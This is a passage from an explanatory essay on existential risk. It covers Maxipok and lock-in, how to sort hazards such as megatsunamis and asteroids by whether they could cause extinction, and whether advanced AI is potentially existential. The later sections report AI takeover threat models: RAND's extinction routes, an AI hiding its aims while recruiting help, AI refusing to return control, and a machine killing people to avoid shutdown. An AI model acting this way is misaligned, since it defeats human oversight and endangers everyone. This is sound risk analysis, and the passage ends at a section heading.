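Maxipok could still be right without Dichotomy if only existential catastrophes had permanent effects. The effects of world wars, dictatorships and changes in values might all fade eventually. MacAskill and Assadi call this view "persistence skepticism", and point out that it supports a narrower rule than Maxipok, which is to maximize the chance that civilisation originating with humans survives. An AI takeover that killed every human wouldn't end that civilisation if the machines carried it on, so someone following the narrower rule wouldn't work on making AI systems share human goals.

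The world-government case depends heavily on how long the effects last. The 5 percent loss applied at all later times. If instead the future lasts a billion years, with its value spread evenly, and people escape the government's influence after 10,000 years, the loss is only 0.00005 percent of the total value. Removing a 1 percent risk of extinction is then about 20,000 times more important. The loss would have to last more than 200 million years to outweigh the benefit of removing that risk.

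MacAskill and Assadi think effects could last that long. A government might give artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, the job of enforcing a constitution. The AGI might keep doing this for so long because digital systems can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and check their goals against an earlier version. Settling space could also have lasting effects. If a group that holds a star system can defend it against much stronger attackers, the first division of space might be permanent.

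Earlier events could affect these moments without being permanent themselves. A dictator who expects to hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and develop AGI before those run out. MacAskill and Assadi consider permanent lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, but this is a judgement rather than a calculation.

A forum commenter doubted that even AGI would stay the same for so long. It would keep learning about the world, which might change what its goals mean to it, and if it sometimes acted at random, people might get a chance to escape. Even a small chance each century adds up over millions of years. In *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt is also generally sceptical of predicting effects beyond a thousand years or so. He makes exceptions for existential catastrophe and what he calls good reflective governance, a way of making decisions that is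 good enough to keep improving itself. He would aim for such governance as well as trying to avoid existential catastrophe, though he thinks we don't yet understand it well enough to commit to a particular version.

### The weaker form of Dichotomy

In forum replies (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*), Cotton-Barratt objects that MacAskill and Assadi chose an unusually strong version of Maxipok and so had to attribute an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy to its supporters. He doubts that Bostrom would have accepted it. He also thinks it is a mistake to call Maxipok false, because it is a heuristic and we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with the alternatives.

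Cotton-Barratt is more sympathetic to a weaker claim about lock-in. People could lock in some things that would have predictable long-term effects and move us away from the best outcomes. He suggests that most of these would make the future less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. They would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so someone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. He stresses that he means "most", not "all", and accepts that an even split of the universe between a good civilisation and a bad one would be an exception.

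This weaker claim is easier to believe than the original Dichotomy, though how plausible it is depends on what gets locked in. If we fix one factor in the five-factor model at a random level and leave the others alone, the future loses more than 90 percent of its value only one time in ten. Locking in a society's inability to notice or correct its mistakes could affect all five factors and do much more damage. The claim is plausible for a regime that suppresses all dissent, but less so for an imperfect rule about asteroid ownership.

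It also doesn't justify using Maxipok in the world-government case, where we know the loss is 5 percent. Someone who can recognise an exception in advance should use the full formula, but someone who can't tell a 5 percent loss from a 95 percent loss may do better with the simpler rule.

Cotton-Barratt also objects that MacAskill and Assadi show only that there might be better actions than those Maxipok recommends, when people need guidance on finding them. Their suggestions include requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and preventing any one country or company from controlling AGI. But they don't show that people who pursue these aims would do better than people who follow Maxipok. Another commenter thought rival governments could agree on Maxipok more easily. China, Russia and the United States might promise not to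 end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should govern it.

A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* raised the separate concern that we may not know how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI development might make it safer, or it might let less careful developers get ahead. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to follow Maxipok, but it is no easier to know which institutions will improve the next billion years.

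### Consequences for the definition

None of the definitions of existential catastrophe requires Dichotomy. Greaves's expected-value formula gives an answer for any distribution of futures, and Bostrom and Ord can speak of destroying humanity's potential even if many futures have intermediate value. But a vague cut-off matters more if futures don't fall into two clusters, whereas it does little harm if they do. If every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely, a cut-off of 50 counts half of all futures as catastrophes, and a cut-off of 10 counts only a tenth.

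If *No Easy Eutopia* is right, the choice of definition matters even more. In the five-factor model, an event that fixed the future's value at 0.02 would leave it 96 percent below the very good future worth 0.48, but only about a third below the expected value of about 0.03. The event looks like an existential catastrophe if we measure potential by the best feasible future, but not if we measure the loss of expected value with α at 50 percent.

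The standard for an "OK" outcome changes what Maxipok recommends. If the standard is the best feasible future, most futures in which humanity survives would not be OK, and maximizing the probability of an OK outcome would include much of the work on values and institutions that MacAskill and Assadi want to add. If the standard is expected value, many of those disappointing futures would be OK, and Maxipok would give no reason to improve them. MacAskill and Assadi advise avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that happen, which people can do without deciding which lock-ins are existential.

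## Sorting hazards by whether they could cause extinction

Someone deciding what to study or prevent usually starts with a list of hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics and giant waves. One way to shorten the list is to ask of each hazard whether it could cause human extinction. This avoids the value judgements that come with asking about lost potential or expected value. But "could" has at least three meanings:

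- Bare possibility: nothing strictly rules out that the hazard causes extinction.
- Credible mechanism: someone can describe believable steps leading from the hazard to the death of everyone.
- Probability cut-off: the chance that the hazard causes extinction within some period is higher than a stated number.

### What each reading lets in

If a hazard counts as potentially existential whenever it is possible for it to cause extinction, nearly every hazard counts. Landslides count because no law of nature prevents thousands of mountainsides from falling into the sea on a day when everyone on Earth is at the coast. Car thefts count because a theft might start an unlikely chain of events that ends in a world war. A list that includes almost every hazard can't help anyone choose what to work on. The US Congress's definition of existential risk has this problem if its word "potential" means mere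 possibility.

The mechanism reading is much more useful, and *Extinction of the human species* mostly relies on it. The review considers a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the main cause of extinction, partly because its author knows of no credible work describing how one could be. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. The review also considers it implausible that soil erosion, deforestation or resource depletion would directly cause extinction, though they could make civilisation less resilient. AI still counts as a potential cause of extinction because researchers have described how people might lose control of a very capable system that is indifferent to their survival.

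Under this reading, a verdict depends on what people know at the time. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to research on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They argued that the bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. Before anyone had worked this out, a careful analyst would have left mirror bacteria off the list, although they would have been just as dangerous. Verdicts can also change the other way. Some researchers once thought the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago nearly wiped out humanity, but more recent evidence suggests that it didn't.

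A hazard may have no known extinction mechanism only because few people have looked for one. *Extinction of the human species* cites Kemp and colleagues' complaint that the worst outcomes of climate change remain "dangerously unexplored". One model the review discusses predicts that a very high concentration of carbon dioxide would break up a type of low cloud and add 8°C of warming, though the modellers stress how uncertain this is. The lack of a known mechanism is strong evidence that a hazard could not cause extinction if scientists understand the hazard well, but weak evidence if it is a new technology.

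To apply the cut-off reading, an analyst has to choose a cut-off probability and a period, then estimate the hazard's chance of causing extinction in that period. The result can depend on the period. A hazard with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction each year has about a 1 in 100,000 chance over a century. If the cut-off is 1 in a million, the hazard is below it over a year but above it over a century.

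An analyst who has made that estimate could use it directly, since converting it to a yes or no loses information. A yes/no question that doesn't depend on probability estimates therefore requires the mechanism reading. Megatsunamis are a good test of that reading because scientists understand them fairly well.

### How a megatsunami forms

Most tsunamis begin when an earthquake moves a long stretch of the sea floor up or down. The wave may be only about 30 centimetres high in the open ocean, but it grows as it enters shallow water. Even the strongest earthquakes rarely produce waves that climb more than about 30 metres up the shore.

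In a megatsunami, falling rock, ice or an asteroid pushes water outwards and upwards all at once. Scientists have not agreed on a minimum height, but writers commonly use the word for waves over 100 metres.

Reports of these waves usually give the run-up, the greatest height the water reaches on a slope. This can be several times the height of the wave. At Lituya Bay in Alaska in 1958, an earthquake shook loose about 30 million cubic metres of rock, and the water went over a ridge 530 metres above sea level, the highest run-up on record. Further down the bay, a father and son in a fishing boat rode the wave over the treetops and survived.

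The second-highest run-up on record is from 10 August 2025, when a mountainside fell into Tracy Arm, a fjord about 50 miles from Juneau, Alaska. In *A 481-meter-high landslide-tsunami in a cruise ship–frequented Alaska fjord*, Shugar, Barnhart and colleagues reconstructed the event from satellite images, seismic records, eyewitness accounts and a field survey. The South Sawyer Glacier had supported the base of the slope. When the glacier retreated, at least 64 million cubic metres of rock fell and produced a breaking wave about 100 metres high, moving at more than 70 metres per second. The water climbed 481 metres up the opposite wall of the fjord.

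The slide at Tracy Arm was about twice as large as the one at Lituya Bay but produced a slightly lower run-up, so the volume of rock alone doesn't determine the height. Eos' *The Forensics of a Skyscraper-Sized Tsunami* explains that both waves were so dramatic partly because the steep sides of a narrow fjord concentrate the falling rock's energy in the water.

### Why the wave fades

Shugar and colleagues give heights at increasing distances from the Tracy Arm landslide. The figures aren't all the same kind of measurement, but the pattern is clear.

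| Place | What the water did |
|---|---|
| Fjord wall opposite the slide | climbed 481 m |
| Outer wall at the first major bend, a few km away | climbed 95–185 m |
| Near the mouth of the fjord, 50–55 km away | left traces 16 m and 35 m up the shore |
| Fords Terror, an inlet about 85 km away | lifted an anchored boat about 3 m |
| Juneau, about 130 km away | rose 0.4 m at a tide gauge |

Kayakers camping about 55 kilometres away woke to find water running past their tent and carrying off one of their kayaks. At Juneau, the wave peaked at about 40 centimetres, down from its original 100 metres.

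In open water, a wave from a small source loses height partly because its energy spreads along a growing circle. The energy in each metre of the wave is therefore inversely proportional to the distance from the source. Since that energy is proportional to the square of the wave's height, the height is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance. Spreading alone would make a wave a tenth as high at 100 kilometres as it was at 1 kilometre.

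Landslide waves fade faster than that because their wavelengths are short. In deep water, short waves of different lengths travel at different speeds, so one tall surge stretches into a long train of lower waves. An earthquake can move hundreds of kilometres of sea floor and make a much longer wave, which keeps its shape better. This is why ordinary tsunamis can be far more deadly than megatsunamis. The Boxing Day tsunami of 2004 killed more than 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean, although its waves were much lower than the one at Lituya Bay.

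A local wave can produce a signal that is detected worldwide without threatening people worldwide. In September 2023 a landslide into Greenland's Dickson Fjord caused a megatsunami, and some of the water kept sloshing from side to side, a motion called a seiche. Space Daily's *In September 2023 a mega-tsunami in Greenland sent tremors* (2026) reports that seismometers across the globe recorded a pulse every 90 seconds for nine days. Tracy Arm produced a similar signal, with a pulse about every 66 seconds for up to 36 hours. In both cases the water stayed in the area, but sensitive instruments can detect very faint shaking thousands of kilometres away.

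### Who is out of reach

To test whether a megatsunami could cause extinction, suppose an implausibly large wave reached every coast in the world and flooded all land up to 530 metres, the height of the ridge at Lituya Bay. Billions of people would die, but hundreds of millions live on higher ground. Addis Ababa alone has millions of inhabitants and lies more than 2,000 metres above sea level. The survivors would still have sunlight, rain and highland farms.

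No landslide could cause anything like this flood. Shugar and colleagues count 27 landslide tsunamis with run-ups of at least 50 metres since 1925, and all of them were local or regional disasters at most. The waves from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa reached 42 metres on the coast of Java and killed more than 30,000 people, but they left nearly all of humanity unharmed.

The collapse of a volcanic island would cause a larger wave. About 73,000 years ago, part of Fogo, one of the Cape Verde Islands, fell into the Atlantic, and the water climbed more than 270 metres up the island of Santiago, 55 kilometres away. In 2001 the geophysicists Steven Ward and Simon Day argued that a similar collapse on La Palma, in the Canary Islands, could send destructive waves across the ocean to the Americas. Later modelling predicted lower waves, but the difference doesn't matter for whether a collapse could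 cause extinction. Even if a 25-metre wave hit every Atlantic coast, it would be a disaster for the people living there but would not reach most of the world's population.

Many slopes collapsing at once is not a credible mechanism for extinction by megatsunami, even though each step is known to be possible. At a rate of 27 in a century, if large landslide tsunamis happen independently, we should expect two on the same day about once in 10,000 years, and three about once in 40 million years. One earthquake might bring down several nearby slopes, and Shugar and colleagues think the melting of glaciers and permafrost has substantially increased the risk across the Arctic. But neither would bring down slopes on every continent on the same day, let alone the thousands that extinction would require.

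We reject the story because the coincidence is too unlikely, not because any step is impossible. So the mechanism reading still depends partly on probability, since "credible" means something like "not wildly improbable". But it requires only a very rough judgement. For example, the case against megatsunamis would be just as strong if large landslides were a hundred times more frequent.

### Why a large asteroid is different

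The asteroid that hit Mexico 66 million years ago, at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, was about ten kilometres across. Simulations suggest it raised a wall of water about 4.5 kilometres high near the impact, with later waves of up to 100 metres in the Gulf of Mexico and up to 14 metres in the North Atlantic and South Pacific. If the waves had been the only effect, animals living far inland would have been safe.

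The danger to the whole world comes from what an impact puts into the air:

1. The impact throws up dust and sulphur, and fires add soot.
2. Some of this material rises above the level where rain would wash it out, and winds spread it around the planet.
3. It blocks sunlight, so temperatures fall and plants stop growing.
4. Harvests fail everywhere, and people begin to starve once they have eaten their stores.

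Living on high ground or far from the sea does not protect people from this. Smoke from burning cities might have a similar effect after a nuclear war. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, though another team expects less soot and milder effects.

A mechanism that would kill most people would not necessarily kill everyone. Five billion deaths would still leave about 3 billion people, and it gets harder for a famine to kill everyone as the number of survivors falls. Suppose the world's food stores would feed 8 billion people for three months. The same food would feed 100 million people for 20 years, if it kept that long and they could get to it, though many of them might still die from cold, disease or fighting over the food.

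This may be why experts disagree about even the largest asteroids. Ord concludes that humanity might survive an impact by a ten-kilometre asteroid, but the risk of extinction would be high. Other scholars believe that some populations would survive. For asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, Ord thinks extinction is less likely but can't be ruled out. The researcher Seth Baum suggests a much lower threshold of 100 metres, but for impacts that might be globally catastrophic rather than for those that might cause extinction.

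The largest asteroids could cause extinction, 100-metre asteroids probably could not, and it is uncertain whether those in between could. Larger asteroids are more dangerous, but there is no obvious size at which extinction becomes possible, so anyone who wants to sort asteroids into two groups has to choose a cutoff.

### How the classes are drawn

People can group hazards into classes in different ways. The ten-kilometre asteroid caused a megatsunami, so an analyst could classify the same event as a megatsunami, an asteroid impact or an ocean impact. The table shows whether several classes are potentially existential under the mechanism reading. A class counts as potentially existential if at least one of its members is.

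| Class | Potentially existential? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Landslides into water | no | The wave can't reach most people |
| Megatsunamis, counting only harm from the wave | no | The same |
| Megatsunamis, counting everything the event does | yes | The class includes very large impacts |
| Ocean impacts by 100-metre asteroids | no | They are too small to darken the sky worldwide |
| Ocean impacts by ten-kilometre asteroids | yes, though some experts expect survivors | Dust and cold affect everyone |
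| All asteroid impacts | yes | The class includes the largest |

An asteroid ten kilometres across would throw up dust even if it hit the ocean. It is wider than the ocean is deep almost everywhere, so it would still blast a crater in the sea bed. The depth of the water matters much more for a 100-metre asteroid.

If a class of hazards counts as potentially existential whenever one of its members could cause extinction, broader classes are more likely to count. "Natural hazards" counts because it includes large asteroid impacts, although it also includes hailstorms. We could avoid this by requiring that every member could cause extinction, but that would exclude "asteroid impacts", because most asteroids are too small to do so.

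The cut-off reading has the opposite problem, because dividing a class of hazards can put every part of it below the cut-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cut-off is a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction this century, and that large asteroids are above it, with a 1 in 100,000 chance. If we divide them into 20 equally likely classes by where they would land, each class has a 1 in 2 million chance. All 20 are then below the cut-off, although the total danger is the same.

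The best remedy is to define each class of hazard by the mechanism that could cause extinction. For asteroids, that means grouping together all impacts large enough to darken the sky for years, wherever they land, and treating smaller impacts separately. Landslide waves then belong with other coastal floods. But this works only after researchers have identified the mechanism, so sorting can't replace that research. It is also harder for a hazard like AI, because people disagree about the mechanism.

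### The case for sorting

Sorting is easy when a hazard has a clear physical limit. We could rule out landslide tsunamis as a direct cause of extinction because the waves fade and most people live out of reach. We didn't need to know how often they happen on each coast, how many people live there or how well warning systems work. An organisation that studies only extinction can use this kind of argument to rule out many hazards quickly and focus on the rest.

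Hazards can also be sorted by whether they could cause extinction even when estimates of the probability are very poor. *Extinction of the human species* reports that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered the chance of extinction mainly from an engineered biological agent "extremely low" but didn't rule it out. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the coming century. These judgements are very far apart, and the review says that robust estimates aren't possible here. But all three researchers would put engineered pathogens on a list of hazards that might cause extinction. That lets them start work without first agreeing on a probability, which they might never do.

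Some people want to sort hazards for a moral reason: they think existential risks should not be traded off against other aims. They might say that no benefit to some people can make up for the loss of everyone, or that nobody has the right to risk the whole species. They might also worry that governments that accept a small risk of extinction for economic growth will keep finding reasons to accept a little more. Which hazards count as existential matters a great deal to people with this view, because they would put those hazards before everything else.

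On the strictest form of the view, we should reduce the risk of extinction as far as we can before spending anything on other aims. This seems much too strong. Suppose a government can either save a million people for certain or reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. If there are 10¹⁶ future lives, Bostrom's cautious figure, reducing the risk saves 10,000 lives in expectation, a hundredth as many as the other option. On the strict view, the government should still let the million die. And since nearly any project might change the risk of extinction by a tiny amount, we might never spend anything on other aims.

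A more moderate version sets a limit on the probability of extinction. A government might insist on keeping the chance of extinction from any one technology below 1 in a million per year, whatever the economic benefits of exceeding that limit, and allow ordinary trade-offs below it. This version is easier to defend and still treats some gambles as unacceptable. But the government has to estimate probabilities to apply the limit, and a list of hazards that could cause extinction would only help it decide which hazards to check.

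Even the strict view requires probabilities. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction still has to divide a budget between asteroids and engineered pathogens, since both could cause it. They may also face a choice that makes one of these hazards less dangerous and another more dangerous. Both decisions depend on how likely each hazard is to cause extinction.

### The case against sorting

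The main practical danger is that people will treat hazards that couldn't cause extinction as unimportant. The village of Nuugaatsiaq in Greenland has been empty since a tsunami struck it in 2017. Cockerill (2026), in *Scientists Warn of a Growing Tsunami Threat Lurking in Greenland's Fjords*, reports that the water rose about 10 metres up the shore there, and that two other large slopes in the area are unstable. The extinction test correctly excludes these slopes, but that is no reason to ignore them.

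A "yes" can also mislead. Large asteroids and engineered pathogens could both cause extinction, but Ord thinks the pathogens are far more likely to do so this century. Readers who see both on the same list might give them equal attention. The list could include a warning that the hazards differ enormously in probability, but readers who take the warning seriously will want to know the probabilities.

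The test can also miss the slower routes to extinction that worry Liu and colleagues, because the argument about megatsunamis shows only that the wave can't kill everyone directly. This limitation matters little for a landslide in a remote fjord, but it could matter a lot for a disaster that damages the whole world without killing everyone.

These objections don't count against using the test only to divide up research, but they are much stronger when a government uses the resulting list to decide what to fund.

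The 2025 landslide and tsunami at Tracy Arm, Alaska, is an example of what such a government would miss. Shugar and colleagues report that more than 20 boats a day visit Tracy Arm and the neighbouring Endicott Arm in summer, including up to six large cruise ships, some carrying as many as 6,000 people. The slope collapsed at 5:26 in the morning. None of these vessels was in Tracy Arm at the time, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks Geophysical Institute's *Study of 2025 Alaska landslide and tsunami contains warnings*. Within minutes the wave reached places where ships commonly stop to view the glacier, so an alert sent after the collapse would have been of limited use.

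Small seismic events in the slope became more frequent over at least a day before the landslide and came every 30 to 60 seconds in the last hours, but scientists recognised the pattern only afterwards. The Alaska Earthquake Center already had a system for detecting landslides as they happen, which had found 35 since 2023, but it focused on Prince William Sound and didn't cover southeast Alaska. To decide whether to extend the system or pay for research into earlier warnings, officials need to know how often slopes collapse, how many people are likely to be nearby, and how many of them a warning could save.

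## Whether advanced AI is potentially existential

Scientists know how quickly landslide waves fade and how dust affects sunlight, so we could rule out landslide tsunamis and include the largest asteroids, but nobody understands advanced AI that well. Landslide tsunamis have also left a record, whereas no AI system has ever taken over a country or killed a large part of humanity, so researchers have no series of smaller disasters to extrapolate from.

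Unlike an asteroid, AI is also changing while people study it. Developers keep building more capable systems, and "advanced AI" includes systems that don't exist yet. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, assumes that someone has built artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any mental task and can also act in the physical world. It is fairly easy to believe that such systems could kill everyone, but much harder to believe that a chatbot could, so people who disagree about whether AI is potentially existential may be thinking of different systems.

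An AI system would also have to cause harm through something else, such as a weapon or control of the food supply. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts, in which people either use extremely powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. If people used AI to create a deadly pathogen, we could classify the hazard as AI or as an engineered pathogen.

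Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, and that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue machine implausible. He worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could end humanity or kill most of it. Nobody knows of one yet, but a superintelligence might find one that would take people centuries to discover. He accepts the sceptic's reply that this is really a worry about scientific ingenuity. Still, AI seems to belong on a list of potentially existential hazards if it makes extinction possible in a way that it otherwise wouldn't be.

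If "potentially existential" means only that a hazard could possibly cause an existential catastrophe, advanced AI qualifies. Axios reports that AI researchers have acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, but landslides also have a non-zero chance of doing that. A more useful test is whether anyone can describe a credible way for a hazard to cause such a catastrophe.

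### RAND's search for a mechanism

In 2025, a team at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but a catastrophe that left survivors would not count.

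The team studied three routes. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the conclusions from RAND's report.

- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, the radiation and the nuclear winter.
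- **Engineered pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to repopulate the Earth. AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but couldn't rule it out.
- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. The team concluded that enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. It called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

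The team also concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of causing it, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people. But Vermeer thinks that someone could plausibly build an AI system with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all.

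On the mechanism reading, advanced AI is potentially existential, with some qualification. The last part of the heating route is well understood, since nobody can live on a planet that is too hot. The earlier part is much vaguer, because the team listed what an AI system would need but did not explain how it would get it.

The team's first requirement also depends on who is acting. A group of people who wanted everyone dead could supply the objective themselves and use AI only for its abilities.

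### Whether the search was wide enough

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND gave no reason why a future AI system would limit itself to the three routes it examined. This is a fair objection to any confident "no", because a search of three routes can find a mechanism but can't show that no other exists. With landslide waves, we didn't have to search every scenario because the same physical limits apply to all of them, but nobody has found a similar limit on what AI could do.

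The Observatory's main complaint was that the team left out loss of control. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the population. Once an AI system had taken control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

The percentage is misleading, because the German army had already invaded and could carry out further threats. An AI system would need an equivalent of that army, and it would still need a reason to kill people who had already surrendered. But the general point is right, because killing everyone gets harder as the survivors scatter and hide, and an attacker in full control of the world could stop them from doing so.

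Before the RAND study, sceptics had questioned whether any known cause of extinction fits AI. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that a rogue superintelligence could cause extinction, but consider this extremely unlikely. They identify three ways one species has driven another extinct: competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing its environment. They argue that none of these applies to AI as it stands, because people supply its electricity and chips, it can't physically hunt us, and people decide how much it affects the climate. They add that a superintelligence would presumably recognise that it depends on us and keep us alive.

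Richards and colleagues allow that this would change if mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making all ran without people. This is close to the RAND team's fourth requirement, so both groups could agree on one thing to watch for. Richards and colleagues expect full automation to take a long time, and they think people could intervene at each major step. But people might not intervene, because each step might save money for the company taking it, and no single step would look like the one that made humanity dispensable.

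Past extinctions are also a poor guide to the risks of new technology. No species before us built nuclear weapons, so a list of past causes of extinction would not have included them either.

The title of their article calls the risk an illusion, but they conclude only that it shouldn't be a global priority. They compare AI with an asteroid strike, which they call a known existential risk. They think it reasonable to spend relatively little on preventing a strike because one is so improbable. They could call AI an existential risk too without changing their advice.

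### What the Munk debaters disagreed about

At the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, four researchers argued in 2023 over whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not.

LeCun suggested that AI posed no existential threat because people would solve its safety problems as they built it. Bengio and Tegmark replied that people had to acknowledge the threat to solve those problems. LeCun was judging AI together with the precautions he expected, while his opponents did not take those precautions for granted. Two engineers could disagree in the same way about whether a dam threatens a valley if it is safe only because a crew maintains it.

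We can separate the hazard of an asteroid from the precautions against it, but the main precaution with AI is to build a different machine, one that reliably does what people want. LeCun thought this would be fairly easy. If he is right, an AI system would probably aim to kill people only if someone gave it that objective, but if he is wrong, a developer could create such a system by mistake. This is a factual disagreement that no definition of "existential threat" would settle.

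Mitchell denied that AI posed an existential threat in the foreseeable future, and argued that talking about one distracted from present harms such as misinformation and bias. But the motion didn't mention a date. If AI could end humanity in 2090, it is potentially existential in the motion's sense. The distraction argument is about priorities, and someone could agree that present harms deserve more attention and still vote for the motion.

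Bengio has since chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which he, Clare, Prunkl and more than 100 other experts published in February 2026. Governments that attended a 2023 summit at Bletchley in Britain asked for this series of reports. Bengio argued one side of the question in 2023, but according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely.

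### People who survive under AI control

The RAND team would not have counted a world in which AI took control and people lived on. Another researcher at RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux, has studied how people could end up in that position without any attack. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he describes three ways it could happen:

- organisations automate decisions that people used to make;
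- AI systems become members of the groups that decide;
- AI systems choose which options people see.

Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. They tracked how many humans and how many AI systems belong to the coalitions that can settle a question. Suppose, for example, that a committee of five people decides by majority vote. If AI systems replace two of them, the three remaining people can still decide anything by agreeing. If AI systems replace a third person, the AI systems can decide everything by themselves, and the two remaining people can decide nothing without them. The third replacement moves control from people to AI systems, although it is no bigger than the first two.

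AI systems that control the options wouldn't need a vote to shape a decision. If a system reduces 50 possible policies to three, people may choose freely among the three and never learn about the other 47.

Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might not recover control from AI systems: the systems would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. The last two would slow recovery, but people can relearn skills and remove AI from institutions over a few generations. Permanent loss of control seems to require AI systems that refuse to give it up and can defend it.

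Whether any of this is an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. The table is based on the assumptions that the future would otherwise have been good and that an existential catastrophe requires losing more than half of the future's expected value.

| Outcome | Extinction? | Destroys potential? | Large loss of expected value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and creates nothing of value | yes | yes | yes |
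| AI keeps control permanently, and people live badly | no | yes | yes |
| AI keeps control permanently, and people live well | no | disputed | depends on the value of self-government |
| People hand control to AI, but will probably take it back | no | no | probably not |

The third outcome is the hardest to classify. Suppose a future in which people govern themselves is worth 100. Someone who cares mainly about welfare might value a comfortable future under AI at 80. Someone who agrees with Boudreaux that people need agency in order to choose and pursue anything else they care about might value the same future at 20. Only the second person would count the loss as an existential catastrophe.

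The claim that AI is potentially existential goes from doubtful to fairly credible when the definition includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction. An AI system that only had to take control wouldn't need to find and kill isolated communities, which was the main obstacle to extinction by pathogen, though it would need to stay in control for a very long time. The broader definition makes no difference for landslide waves, since they couldn't destroy humanity's potential either.

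### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A "decisive" risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An "accumulative" risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

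The best-known decisive scenario is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom argues that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a trivial one, and that some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, would help it achieve almost any goal. The machine might therefore kill people to stop them switching it off, or to use the materials they are made of. An AI system could thus meet the RAND team's first requirement, the objective of killing everyone, by acquiring that objective as a step towards something else, even if nobody had given it that objective.

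Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario is set in 2040 and doesn't involve a superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

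In the decisive scenario, one system causes the damage and can reach nearly everything. In the accumulative scenario, many systems each damage some part of society, and damage in one part makes other parts more fragile. Boudreaux's scenario doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it develops gradually but nothing collapses, and it ends with AI systems in charge of a society that still works.

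Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing extinction or permanent ruin, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. The COVID-19 pandemic showed this when a disease from one region disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread across the whole world, but not why it would be permanent. The survivors would still have farmland, books and tools, and the scenario doesn't identify anything that would stop them from rebuilding. It is a credible route to a global catastrophe, but it needs another step to become existential.

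Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers could monitor for warning signs and test the idea with simulations. But such a flexible mechanism makes sorting hazards difficult, because someone could describe international finance or social media in a similar way, with a series of failures that leaves society too weak to survive the next shock. If such a story is enough to make a hazard potentially existential, the list of these hazards could become very long.

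The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks weakens the argument that existential risk is a distraction. If Kasirzadeh is right, work on misinformation, surveillance and insecure software also reduces existential risk, so Mitchell and her opponents would have reason to support some of the same projects. Other measures would depend on the kind of risk. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development for decisive risks, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor different parts of society and share what they find.

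### The evidence from 2026

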